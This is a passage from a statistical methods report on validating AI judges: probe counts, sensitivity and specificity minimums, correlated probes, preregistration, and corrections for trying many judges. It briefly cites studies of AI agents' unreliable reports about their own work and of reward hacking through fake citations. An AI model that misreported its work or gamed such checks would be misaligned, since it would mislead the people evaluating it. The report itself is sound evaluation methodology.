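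If testers find that a judge's missed failures and false alarms cancel out, they can rely on this only near the failure rate at which they measured it. For example, a judge that detects failures with 80% sensitivity and 97.8% specificity will report a failure rate of about 10% when the true rate is 10%. If a worse model fails 40% of the time, the same judge will report only 33%.

### When the result is a comparison

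Some studies care less about the failure rate itself than about which model has the lower one. In the first section's example, a true lead of 40 points appeared as 24. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the general rule:

reported difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets is called Youden's J. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a J of 0.8, so a true difference of five points is reported as four. If five points is the smallest true difference that matters, and testers need a reported difference of at least four points to act, they can set the minimum J at 0.8. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which always ranks judges in the same order as J.

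In an example from Collot and colleagues, two judges grade 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which are violations. Judge A catches 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%), and Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge.

That conclusion depends on how the rate will be used. When the true violation rate is 8.3%, A would give 19.6% and B 11.6%, so B is better if the rate will be published uncorrected. Even for comparing models, A's advantage is small here. It preserves more of the true difference, but its rates also vary more from sample to sample, so near this violation rate the ratio of the difference to the random variation is only about 1% higher for A than for B.

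### What a score on 50 probes can show

A judge's score on a set of probes is an estimate of its true accuracy, so a poor judge can pass by luck. Suppose testers use 50 probes and accept any judge that gets at least 45 right. A judge whose true accuracy is 85% passes about 22% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is 95% passes about 96% of the time. Statisticians use the term "operating characteristic" for the way a test's pass probability depends on true quality.

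A judge that is exactly 90% accurate passes about 62% of the time. More probes better separate judges well above the threshold from those well below it, but a judge at the threshold still has a slightly better than even chance of passing. With 200 probes and a pass mark of 180, a judge that is 85% accurate passes about 3% of the time, and one that is 90% accurate passes about 56% of the time.

Testers who want stronger evidence can require the lower end of a confidence interval, not just the observed score, to reach the threshold. A score of 45 out of 50 is 90%, but at 95% confidence it supports only the claim that the judge's accuracy is at least 80%, because a judge with 80% accuracy would score 45 or more about one time in twenty.

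The smallest test that can support "at least 90%" accuracy has 29 probes and allows no errors. A judge that is right 90% of the time gets all *n* independent probes right with probability 0.9^*n*. This is 5.2% for 28 probes and 4.7% for 29, so 29 is the fewest probes that keep the chance of a perfect score below 5%. Allowing one error raises the requirement to 46 probes, and allowing five raises it to 103.

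The stricter rule rejects many good judges unless the set is large:

| Pass rule | True accuracy 85% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 45 of 50 right | 22% | 62% | 96% | >99% |
| All 29 right | 1% | 5% | 23% | 75% |
| At least 98 of 103 right | <1% | 5% | 59% | >99% |
| At least 224 of 240 right | <1% | 5% | 90% | >99% |

The last three rules all require the lower bound to reach 90%, and they differ only in how often they accept a judge whose true accuracy is above that. A 95% accurate judge would fail the 29-probe test more than three times in four. Before choosing the number of probes, testers should therefore set one accuracy that the test should rarely accept and a higher one that it should rarely reject. If these are 90% and 95%, they need about 240 probes. If they are 90% and 99%, 46 probes with at most one error allowed are enough.

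Requiring only the observed score to reach the threshold is reasonable when wrongly accepting a judge would do little harm, for example because people will review its verdicts. Requiring the lower bound to reach the threshold is better when nobody will check the verdicts again. A tester can also use a modest number of probes and require a higher observed score. For example, requiring 98 of 103 is the same as setting the pass mark at 95%.

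Few studies choose their sample size this way. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, describes current practice as ad hoc, with studies reporting agreement figures but giving no formal basis for their design. Kim proposes a power calculation for studies where a judge scores every output and people score a subset. The calculation allocates more human ratings to the kinds of output where the judge's scores predict human scores poorly.

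### Good and bad probes need separate counts

The arithmetic above applies to sensitivity and specificity separately. To support the two minimums derived for a 10% failure rate, a judge would need to classify 149 good probes (for 98% specificity) and 14 bad ones (for 80% sensitivity) without an error. A set of 163 probes split equally between good and bad would have too few good ones.

A large set of labels can still include very few from one class. The catalogue study had only three labels for items outside one of its catalogues. A judge that got all three right would have a measured rate of 100%, but we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate was at least 37%. When the researchers used their judge's measured rates to correct the results for that catalogue, three of the four corrected figures were negative.

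*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports the counts behind its judge's accuracy rates, so readers can assess the evidence. The judge, which decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point, recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (97%). At 95% confidence, the true rates are at least about 79% and 92%.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how much harder it can be to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit when the judge's accuracy is uncertain. They first convert the limit into the failure rate that the judge would report. For a limit of 10% and a judge that is correct on 90% of failures and 90% of passes, this is the 18% in the first table. They then lower this converted limit to allow for sampling error, including error in the judge's measured rates.

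Suppose the judge grades 10,000 outputs, testers have measured its error rates on 50 good and 50 bad probes, and they accept a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, a model's reported failure rate must be below 11.6% for it to be certified. False alarms alone would give a flawless model a reported rate of 10%, so a model with a true failure rate of about 2% has only an even chance of certification. With 500 good probes, the limit rises to 15.8%, and a model with a true failure rate of about 7% has the same chance. Using 500 bad probes and 50 good ones barely changes the limit from 11.6%, because most of the outputs are good and the judge's errors on those have the largest effect.

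Lee and colleagues offer a rough guide to the number of labels needed for a precise corrected score. In their example, the judge passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, and its reported pass rate is 30%. About 200 labelled cases, half good and half bad, give a confidence interval narrower than ten percentage points. But that reported rate implies that almost none of the outputs are good, so the interval is narrow partly because it stops at zero. If the same judge reported 50%, their variance formula would give an interval of about 21 points, and narrowing it to ten would take nearly 900 labelled cases.

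To reduce the number of labels needed, Lee and colleagues also suggest that testers first label about ten cases of each kind, estimate which kind contributes more to the uncertainty, and then use most of the remaining labeling budget on that kind.

### Why related probes count for less

All these calculations assume that the judge's errors on different probes are independent. They usually aren't when several probes come from one template or source text. If a judge can't interpret a table of side effects, it may fail every probe based on that table.

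For groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of independent probes that would provide the same precision:

effective number = number of probes / (1 + (probes per group − 1) × correlation within groups)

Suppose 100 probes come from 20 templates, with five probes each. If results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 probes give about as much information as 33 independent ones. If the judge always gets either all five right or all five wrong, they give only as much as 20. This matters most for tests that allow no errors. If results within a template are always the same, ten templates with ten probes each support only a claim of "at least 74%", even when the judge gets all 100 probes right.

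*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) studies whether judges notice that a document is out of date. Its test items share clauses, so it counts its main results over 14 clauses and treats rates pooled over items as descriptive. Any comparison with fewer than ten clauses automatically counts as no evidence of a difference.

Another common method is the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random and recalculates the statistic. The study of AI reviewers drew whole papers in this way when it estimated how often reviewers made similar points. But it treated the 164 pairs used to test the judge as independent, which would understate the uncertainty if many came from the same papers.

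Resampling can't make up for having few groups. Reynolds applied the cluster bootstrap to 54 outputs from three models on 18 test items, grouped by item, and got an interval of −0.10 to 0.54 for the judge's kappa on task success. Reynolds warns that this interval is probably too narrow, because the method tends to understate uncertainty with as few as 18 groups. New source texts would help more than further variations on the existing ones.

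### Separate minimums for the two kinds of error

Overall accuracy can be high even when a judge misses most of the bad outputs. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students and asked for feedback that would help the students fix them. All 14 models then judged one another's feedback. Experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Labelling the five that the researchers added to an existing dataset took an estimated 200 hours.

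Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues treat valid feedback as the positive class, whereas this report treats invalid feedback as positive, so here these judges have specificity above 96% and sensitivity below 25%. Overall accuracy hid the low sensitivity because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be 90.7% accurate and meet a 90% threshold, but a judge that passed everything would be 92.5% accurate.

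This judge would also be poor at comparing models. According to the experts, 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's feedback was valid, compared with 86.5% of GPT-4's. Because the judge's J is 0.21, it would reduce this lead of 8.9 points to 1.9.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback. At the average rate of invalid feedback, 7.5%, its accuracy would be about 82%, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would prefer the other judge, which misses three quarters of the invalid feedback. Gemini's J of 0.37 makes it better at separating models, but it would report about 19% of the feedback as invalid. Neither judge would meet sensible minimums for both the share of invalid feedback caught and the share of valid feedback passed.

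Combining judges made the final score more accurate but did not fix this weakness. The worst single judge misstated one model's share of valid feedback by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 judges reduced the largest error to 14.8 points, and to 4.8 after the researchers repaired many missing or unreadable verdicts. Rejecting any feedback that at least four judges called invalid reduced it to 2.8 points, but this rule still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. Its scores were accurate largely because failures were rare and the two kinds of error partly cancelled. If half the feedback had been valid, the same error rates would have produced a score of 82%.

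These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the study covers one task, so its error rates may not apply to current models. But newer judges can have the same difficulty. *RAILS* (2026), which proposes a way to verify AI agents' work before they are paid, tested nine judges on agents' reports about their own work. Four, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, approved no defective work but only 42% to 50% of legitimate work. Every judge that approved more than 70% of legitimate work also approved at least 43% of defective work. None of the nine would have passed a threshold that required approving at least 90% of legitimate work and rejecting at least 90% of defective work.

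Testers in this position can require less accuracy on probes where errors do less harm. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) used a judge to grade how models combine two programmers' conflicting edits. On 292 labelled examples, the judge accepted no bad solutions but only 64.6% of the good ones. The researchers considered this acceptable because rejecting good solutions can only understate a model's success. Their argument for a conservative score is sound if the judge also rejects bad solutions outside this set. In a separate check on 20 cases, a version of the judge with a different task description accepted two of the four bad solutions.

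### A margin over the constant judge

A judge should also be more accurate on the same probes than the best judge that always gives the same verdict. Compared with a judge that passes everything, it gains one correct verdict for each bad output it catches and loses one for each good output it fails. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the gains exceed the losses only when more than 10% of outputs are bad, and at exactly 10% both judges are 90% accurate.

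Separate minimums exclude a constant judge, because one of its two rates is always zero. Comparing a judge with a constant one is still useful when a study reports only accuracy or uses more than two labels. It also puts high accuracy figures in context. In the study by Tang and Qu, a panel of three models was 94.9% accurate at checking pairs of sentences, and a single person was 86.9% accurate. But 94.5% of the pairs were good, so approving every pair would have been almost as accurate as the panel, which found only 11% of the bad pairs.

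*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives a starker example, a judge that predicts which of two versions, A or B, won a test with real users. When its repeated votes were unanimous, it was right 75.8% of the time, but B had won 93.9% of those cases. The judge chose A six times, wrongly each time, and missed both cases that A had won. Its kappa was −0.10, slightly worse than chance. The researchers therefore set all their thresholds in terms of kappa.

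Reynolds's adversarial-pragmatics pilot, with its test items about commands and quoted commands, shows how such a comparison looks across several kinds of label. These are the results for the first judge on the 54 outputs, measured against Reynolds's provisional labels:

| Label | Agreement | Constant judge | Kappa | Less common labels recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Task success | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.26 | 0 of 11 partial successes |
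| Policy compliance | 88.9% | 85.2% | 0.45 | 3 of 7 violations |
| Safety risk | 72.2% | 79.6% | 0.14 | 0 of 11 risky outputs |
| Refusal | 98.1% | 96.3% | 0.79 | 2 of 2 refusals |

The 88.9% for policy compliance is close to the usual threshold, but it is only two outputs better than calling everything compliant. The 98.1% for refusal is one output better than calling nothing a refusal. The judge recognised both refusals, but two cases are far too few to show that it would recognise others.

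Reynolds then tried two other judges, with and without the expected behaviour in the prompt. The best combination agreed with the human labels on task success 77.8% of the time, 11 points above the constant judge. But it never used the label "partial", so it missed all 11 partial successes. Beating the constant judge is therefore a minimum requirement, and each label that the result depends on still needs its own check.

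The margin must also exceed sampling error. Since both judges answer the same probes, testers can compare them using only the probes that exactly one judge gets right. If the judge being tested is right on 12 of these and the constant judge on 8, the tested judge has four more correct verdicts, but a fair coin would produce at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about 25% of the time.

### Where published thresholds come from

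Most published thresholds are set by convention rather than calculated from how much error a result can tolerate. *Trusting your judges*, a guide for an evaluation tool in the Drupal website software, sets the standard for trusting a judge at correctly identifying at least 90% of failures and 90% of passes. The figure follows practitioners' advice and is the same for every site. Using two minimums is better than using overall accuracy, but when the true failure rate is 1%, a judge that just meets both minimums reports a failure rate of 10.8%.

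Others use similarly round numbers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* registered a threshold of 90% agreement on three labels, and Qian and colleagues required a correlation of 0.80 and a weighted kappa of 0.60. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a correlation above 0.7 as an example but advises testers to set a threshold suited to their field. A correlation threshold can pass a biased judge, because a judge that scores every output one point too low still correlates perfectly with the human scores.

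Verbal scales for agreement are conventions, but readers can mistake their labels for findings. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) describes its judge's kappa of 0.71 as "substantial" agreement, a term from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 and themselves called arbitrary. The study's human comparison is more informative because it shows that the judge agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. Pairs of annotators had a kappa of 0.76 on the same 90 cases.

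In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four judges had an agreement statistic of 0.867, above what the paper calls the "conventional 0.80 threshold". The statistic measured only how well the judges agreed with each other, though the study also checked one of them against people.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a correlation of 0.80, citing "widely accepted conventions". It then identifies judges whose average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the average kappa between people, which was 0.801. Human agreement is a sensible standard for a judge that replaces human graders, but meeting it doesn't show that the judge or the graders are accurate enough to support the result.

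A judge used for a different purpose can need a very different threshold. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses judges only to get more precise estimates from a small set of human labels, and corrects for the judge's bias. It recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and advises against using a judge whose squared correlation with them is below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45). By the usual formula for this type of correction, such a judge helps at most as much as having 25% more human labels. The cutoff is still a choice, but it corresponds to a practical benefit. The 30 labels are not meant to certify a judge, and a score of 27 out of 30 would support only a claim of "at least 76%".

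#### KG2Cypher's three criteria

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KG2Cypher*, explain why they use several criteria at once. Their system creates training examples that pair a question in Korean with a database query. A judge scores each pair 0, 1 or 2 for faithfulness, fluency and completeness, and people review those that lose points. The researchers tested the judge on 200 examples with human scores, using three statistics:

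- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human one.
- Adjacent agreement is the share of scores within one point of the human score.
- Catch rate is the share of examples with a human deduction on which the judge also deducts points.

No single statistic is enough to validate a judge, as a simulation of faulty judges on 200 invented examples showed. A judge that scored everything one point too low could have 100% adjacent agreement, but its mean absolute error revealed the bias. A judge that guessed at random caught some faulty examples by luck but failed on adjacent agreement and mean absolute error.

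The catch rate is needed because a judge can score well on mean absolute error and adjacent agreement while missing every deduction. Suppose people deduct one point from 20 of 200 examples and give the rest full marks. A judge that always gives full marks has a mean absolute error of only 0.10 and adjacent agreement of 100%, but a catch rate of zero.

There are therefore good reasons to combine the criteria, but the choice of their levels is less clear. Choi and colleagues set the limit for mean absolute error at 0.27 without deriving it. The judge's error on faithfulness was 0.314 at first, so it failed. After a model revised the scoring guide three times, using people's comments on the judge's mistakes, the error fell to 0.251 and the judge passed. It passed by 0.019, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.03 on 200 examples. The measured error may also be too low if the comments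 came from the same examples.

The judge passed on fluency with a catch rate of 54%, so the minimum must have been at most 54%. Whether that catch rate is enough depends on how many faulty examples are acceptable in the training data. Suppose 20% of examples have a fault, and the judge catches 60% of these and raises no false alarms. About 9% of the examples it accepts would then be faulty. Reducing this to 2% would require a catch rate of about 92%.

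## Fixing the threshold before judges are compared

The pass rates in the previous section assume that testers run one judge once. Most testers have many candidates. For example, five models, three prompts, two cuts between pass and fail, and a choice of one vote or three make 60 combinations, and deciding which awkward probes to leave out adds more. If testers try many of these and report the one that scores best, or the one that supports the result they hoped for, they are selecting a judge post hoc. They can do this without intending to deceive anyone, because each choice can look reasonable on its own.

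### How luck adds up over several judges

With 50 probes and a pass mark of 45, a judge whose true accuracy is 85% passes about 22% of the time. If testers try several such judges and the judges err independently:

chance that at least one passes = 1 − (1 − 0.22)^(number of judges)

| Judges tried | At least one passes | Average score of the best judge |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 22% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 39% | 87.8% |
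| 3 | 52% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 71% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 92% | 92.3% |

A test that usually rejects a judge with 85% accuracy will therefore almost always accept at least one of ten such judges. The highest score among the ten averages 92.3%, which overstates that judge's accuracy by about seven points because testers picked it partly for its luck on these probes. On new outputs it will be right 85% of the time, like the other nine.

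Real judges share many of their errors, which makes the problem smaller. Suppose the ten judges always agree on 25 of the 50 probes and err independently on the other 25, with 85% accuracy on each half. The chance that at least one passes falls from 92% to 62%, and the average best score falls to 90%. If all ten gave identical verdicts on every probe, the chance would be 22%, the same as for a single judge.

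Mania, Miller and colleagues (*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, 2019) found this kind of similarity among 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. They offer this as one reason why researchers have reused the same image benchmark for years with little sign of inflated scores. Candidate judges that differ only in their prompts are probably similar too, but testers rarely know how similar, so they can't rely on shared errors to keep many tries from inflating the scores.

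### Choosing a judge for its result

The choice of judge can be biased even when the judge passes the threshold fairly. Suppose two judges are both 90% accurate on a set of probes that is half good and half bad. The first has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 82%, and the second has a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 98%. On a model that truly fails 10% of the time, the first judge reports a failure rate of 26% and the second reports 10%. A company that ran both and preferred the lower figure could publish it and truthfully state that its judge was 90% accurate.

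Vaugrante and Hagendorff found, when they switched between models, that real judges with similar accuracy can also differ widely in leniency, though less than these two. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge tends to accept wrong answers it would also have given. Someone who wants one provider's model to do well could therefore pick a judge from that provider.

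Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much freedom such choices give researchers. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several wordings of each prompt, then used the resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the reference labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. For 68.3% of those with a true effect, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction.

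Those figures describe what a determined researcher could achieve. But even with the best models in the study, an honest researcher who picked a reasonable combination at random would have reached a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. The risk approached 70% for results close to the threshold for statistical significance. The rates may differ for judges, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and labelled texts instead of grading other models' outputs. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their configuration in advance and report every combination they tried.

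### What a registration contains

A useful registration settles every decision that testers could otherwise change after seeing a score. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides a template for studies that use language models, and much of it also suits judges. Researchers using it specify the full prompt and settings, what counts as a valid reply, and the rate of invalid replies above which they will abandon a model and move to the next.

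The table below lists what to set for a judge before comparing it with others. The right-hand column gives an invented example for a judge that checks whether summaries are faithful to medical reports.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Dated model version and full prompt | Judge 1: model A, version of 3 November. Judge 2: model B, version of 20 October. Same prompt, attached |
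| Settings | Temperature, reasoning, reply length, service used | Default temperature, medium reasoning, at most 4,000 tokens, provider's own service |
| Votes and ties | Number of calls and how to combine them | Three calls, converted to pass or fail before counting. A tie is a fail |
| Label map | Which fine labels pass | "Supported" passes. "Partly supported", "unsupported" and "cannot tell" fail |
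| Probes | Number of each kind and the file's hash | 103 good and 103 bad summaries, each of a different report. Hash attached |
| Decision metric | The statistic that settles acceptance | The lower of sensitivity and specificity |
| Diagnostic metrics | Statistics that only explain errors | Cohen's kappa, table of fine labels, share of split votes |
| Threshold | The value needed to pass | At least 99 of 103 correct on each kind |
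| Exclusions | When to drop a probe, a reply or a judge | Replace a probe only if two people who have seen no verdicts agree that its label is wrong. Retry an unreadable reply once, then leave it out of the vote. Reject a judge with over 5% unreadable replies |
| Order | Which judge goes first, and when to stop | Judge 1. Run judge 2 only if judge 1 fails |
| After a failure | What testers may change or reuse | Leave judge 2 unchanged. If both fail, move the probes to the working set and write new ones |
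| Deviations | How to log departures from the plan | Date, change, reason, and whether anyone had seen results. Report the outcome with and without the change |

The hash, a checksum of the file, lets testers prove later that they used the registered probes without publishing them beforehand.

The example's threshold accounts for testing two candidates. If only one judge were tested, it could make five errors in 103 and still support a claim of at least 90% accuracy. With two candidates, the limit of four errors keeps the total chance of accepting a judge that is less than 90% accurate on either kind of probe below 4%. Only very good judges pass reliably under this limit. A judge that is 98% accurate on both kinds passes 89% of the time, and one that is 95% accurate on both passes only 17% of the time.

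Studies have begun to register such details. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, for instance, registered its hypotheses, analysis and exclusion rules before its author queried any model. It also published the hash of its question set and recorded its departures from the plan.

#### Gaps in a real registration

Even a careful plan can leave a decision open. Sunkavalli preregistered the hypothesis that the best judge's error would be smaller than the typical difference between two trained human raters. This held on one of the four sets of English essays. Sunkavalli hadn't specified in advance how many sets it had to hold on, so the hypothesis would succeed if one set was enough but fail if most were required. Sunkavalli disclosed both readings and chose the stricter one.

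A second hypothesis concerned halo, the tendency of a rater's overall impression to affect every separate score. Sunkavalli predicted that judges would exceed human raters on a measure of halo by more than 0.10. The judges averaged 0.264 and the humans 0.148, a difference of 0.116, so the average judge exceeded the margin. But only five of the 12 judges did so individually, and the registration didn't say whether the average or the number of judges would decide. One more sentence in the plan would have resolved each ambiguity. A good way to find such ambiguities is to have a colleague apply the plan to invented results, including a few near misses, and check whether any allow two verdicts.

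### Testing several candidates fairly

Registration by itself doesn't change the arithmetic of repeated tries. If testers register ten judges and a pass mark of 45, the chance that a poor judge gets through is still 92%. What registration adds is that readers know there were ten. Testers can then reduce the risk itself in several ways, with different costs:

| Procedure | A judge passes when all ten are 85% accurate | A 95% accurate judge passes if tested |
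|---|---:|---:|
| Test all ten, require 45 of 50 | 92% | 96% |
| Test in a fixed order, stop at the first to reach 45 | 92% | 96% |
| The same, with at most three judges | 52% | 96% |
| Test all ten, require 48 of 50 | 13% | 54% |
| Choose one judge on other probes, then require 45 of 50 | 22% | 96% |

The first column again assumes independent errors.

#### A fixed order

Testing judges in a registered order until one passes prevents testers from choosing among the successful ones. When ten judges are all 85% accurate, at least two reach the threshold of 45 about 68% of the time, and testers who ran all ten could pick whichever passing judge gave the most convenient result. However, a fixed order doesn't lower the chance that some poor judge passes. Medical trials often test hypotheses in a fixed order without any correction, but they stop at the first failure, and stopping at the first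 success doesn't give the same protection.

A fixed order works best when the list is short and the most promising judge comes first. Testers can rank the candidates on the working set. If the first judge is good, it will probably pass, and testers won't need to try the others, which might pass by luck.

#### A correction for the number of tries

The simplest correction divides the acceptable risk by the number of candidate judges, and it holds whether or not the judges share errors. For a single judge, 29 probes without an error are enough to support a claim of at least 90% accuracy with 95% confidence. The best of ten judges needs 51, and the best of 100 needs 73. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds only about 22 probes, so the correction is practical if testers plan for it. When the number of probes is already fixed, the correction makes accurate judges more likely to fail. With 50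 probes, the pass mark rises from 45 to 48, and a 95% accurate judge then fails almost half the time.

This correction is stricter than necessary when judges make similar errors. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2022) describes one that adapts to the similarity. The method is to draw many random samples from the test cases, score every candidate on each, and measure how far the luckiest candidate tends to rise above its usual score. This gives a lower limit on the winner's true accuracy. If the candidates make nearly the same errors, their scores rise and fall together and the correction is small.

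#### Separate selection and confirmation sets

The other approach is to choose the judge on one set of probes and test only that judge on another. Its score on the second set needs no correction for the number of candidates tried on the first. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends the same division for scientific data, with researchers forming hypotheses on an exploration set and confirming them on held-out data.

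The drawback is that testers need more probes and may pick the wrong judge. Suppose one of ten judges is 95% accurate and the other nine are 85% accurate. On a selection set of 50 probes, the best judge scores highest only about three times in four. Rink and Brannath therefore suggest taking several promising candidates to the final test and correcting for the number tested. In their simulations, this found better models than taking only one, especially when data were scarce, and gave lower confidence limits that were about as high. They simulated standard statistical classifiers, but the method needs only each candidate's verdicts and the correct answers, which testers of judges also have.

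For most testers, separate sets are the best default because the final score needs no correction and is easy to explain. Correcting the score makes more sense when labels are too expensive to collect enough for two sets.

LifeSearch, the benchmark for agents that write research reports, had neither. Wang and colleagues compared 11 judge configurations on 402 human labels, chose the most accurate, and cited its accuracy on those same labels, 84.25%, as evidence for it. That figure is probably a little too high, because the winner beat the runner-up, the same model with more reasoning, by the equivalent of one label, while the random error on 402 labels is nearly two percentage points. The bias is unlikely to be large, since the three best configurations all used that model and presumably shared most of their errors.

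Wang and colleagues also asked people to rank whole reports from seven systems, and these rankings largely agreed with the benchmark's. The agreement supports the benchmark's ordering of the systems, but not the accuracy of individual verdicts. The researchers could have chosen the judge using ten of the 20 labelled reports and measured its accuracy on the other ten.

### When earlier results shape later judges

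The corrections above assume that testers list all the candidates before seeing any results. But testers often see a judge fail, change its prompt and try again, so the later judges depend on what the earlier results revealed about the probes. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse.

Adaptive reuse of the same probes can inflate scores much faster than comparing a fixed list of judges. For a fixed list, the largest gap between observed and true accuracy grows roughly with √(log *k* / *n*), where *k* is the number of judges and *n* the number of probes. With adaptive reuse, it can grow with √(*k* / *n*). For example, someone could make 51 judges that decide by coin toss and learn only each judge's score on 50 probes. They could then reverse the verdicts of every judge that scored below half and take the majority vote of all 51. This panel would score about 79% on those probes on average, but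 its expected accuracy on new probes would still be 50%.

Using the locked probes to choose a panel's members or weights is a milder version of building that panel. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the risk of inflated scores from reusing a test set is greatest when there are only two possible answers. The number of attempts needed for the same inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. Pass/fail probes therefore become unreliable after especially few attempts. With only two possible verdicts, anyone who sees which probes a judge got wrong can work out the correct verdict on all of them.

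In practice, adaptive reuse has done less damage than the theory allows. Feldman and colleagues' best deliberate attack on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, raised the score by only about three points after 5,000 attempts. But sets of probes are far smaller, so their scores are less reliable even without adaptive reuse. According to Mania and colleagues, a standard calculation shows with 95% confidence that ImageNet can score more than 250,000 models, all listed in advance, to within one point of their true accuracy. With 50 probes, that confidence is possible for only one judge that is 85% accurate, even if the margin is widened to ten points.

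One remedy is to reveal less about the held-out results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that short answers from the held-out set limit how far anyone can overfit to it. The shortest answer is a single bit, such as whether a judge reached the threshold. Suppose a colleague keeps the probes and tells the developers only "pass" or "fail", and they stop at the first pass. When they build each new judge, all they have learned from the probes is that the previous ones failed. Ten repaired judges therefore carry no more risk than ten listed in advance, and the correction for ten tries is enough.

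However, developers learn nothing about why a judge failed, so they need a good working set to diagnose the failure. Replacing the probes after each failure avoids this problem but takes more work. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends a similar routine for benchmark contests, in which each of several test sets becomes a development set after use.

### The limits of registration

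A threshold or analysis can be registered in advance and still be a poor choice. For example, a minimum of 90% for sensitivity and specificity is far too low when failures are rare. Sunkavalli's registered comparison of halo used different essays and scoring rules for the judges and the people. A later, unregistered check is better evidence because it used the same essays and rules for both. It found that no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli reports both results and labels the later one exploratory. Registration should work this way, so that readers can see which analyses came first and researchers can still add better ones.

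A registration is also hard to enforce when the same people write the probes, run the judges and file the plan. They can run all ten judges first and then register the one that does best, or write probes that suit a judge whose weaknesses they already know. Sunkavalli kept the plan's hash in a version-control system under the author's own control and uploaded the files to a public repository only after collecting the data. The hash shows that the plan is unchanged, but outsiders cannot confirm when it was written, as Sunkavalli acknowledges.

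Thomas and colleagues consider this a general weakness of registration with language models. In most sciences, registration works because the data don't exist yet, but researchers can always try a released model in secret before they register. They propose that researchers register a study to be run on the first suitable model released afterwards. To test the idea, they ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models, in two tasks where the true effect was zero. One task was to spot AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, which they assumed people had written. The other was to say which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average.

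In the peer-review task, 23 combinations of model, prompt and settings produced a false effect, and 17 of these effects disappeared with the next model. In the food task, 32 of 44 disappeared. Both rates are good, but chance explains much of the second. About 24% of all valid combinations in the food task produced a false effect, and 27% of the false effects recurred with the next model. A combination that had produced a false effect was therefore hardly more likely than any other to do so again, and fresh data would probably have removed most of these effects too. In the peer-review task, 26% of the false effects recurred, while 12% of all combinations produced one, so some prompts did produce false effects with more than one model.

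Waiting for a new model would have taken about two weeks on average, and testers would still have had to validate that model as a judge. New probes offer similar protection with less inconvenience. Testers register the judge and the threshold, and then someone else writes the probes, or at least withholds the labels until the verdicts are in. If that isn't possible, testers can file the plan with a public registry that dates it, and publish the time of every call to the judge. This makes cheating harder to hide, though testers could still run trials from another account.

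Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of research on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly checked it against people. An unregistered check is much better than none, and a team with little time should spend it on probes and labels first. Recording the threshold and the list of judges on a dated page takes perhaps an hour more.

#### Using every judge instead of choosing one

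Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, questions whether evaluators should select judges at all. Li tested panels of 38 to 174 judges on four benchmarks in which judges pick the better of two answers. Li used half of the labelled pairs to learn how far to trust each judge and to correct the panel's confidence, and the other half to evaluate the result. "Calibrate" is used here in its other sense, matching the panel's confidence to how often it is right.

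On all four benchmarks, panels of all the judges gave better probabilities than panels of the three or five most accurate judges. On RewardBench 2, the average penalty for misplaced confidence was 0.006 with all 174 reward models and 0.013 with the best five. In the main comparisons, the full panel did not give better probabilities than a smaller one in only one case, against the ten best judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction-following.

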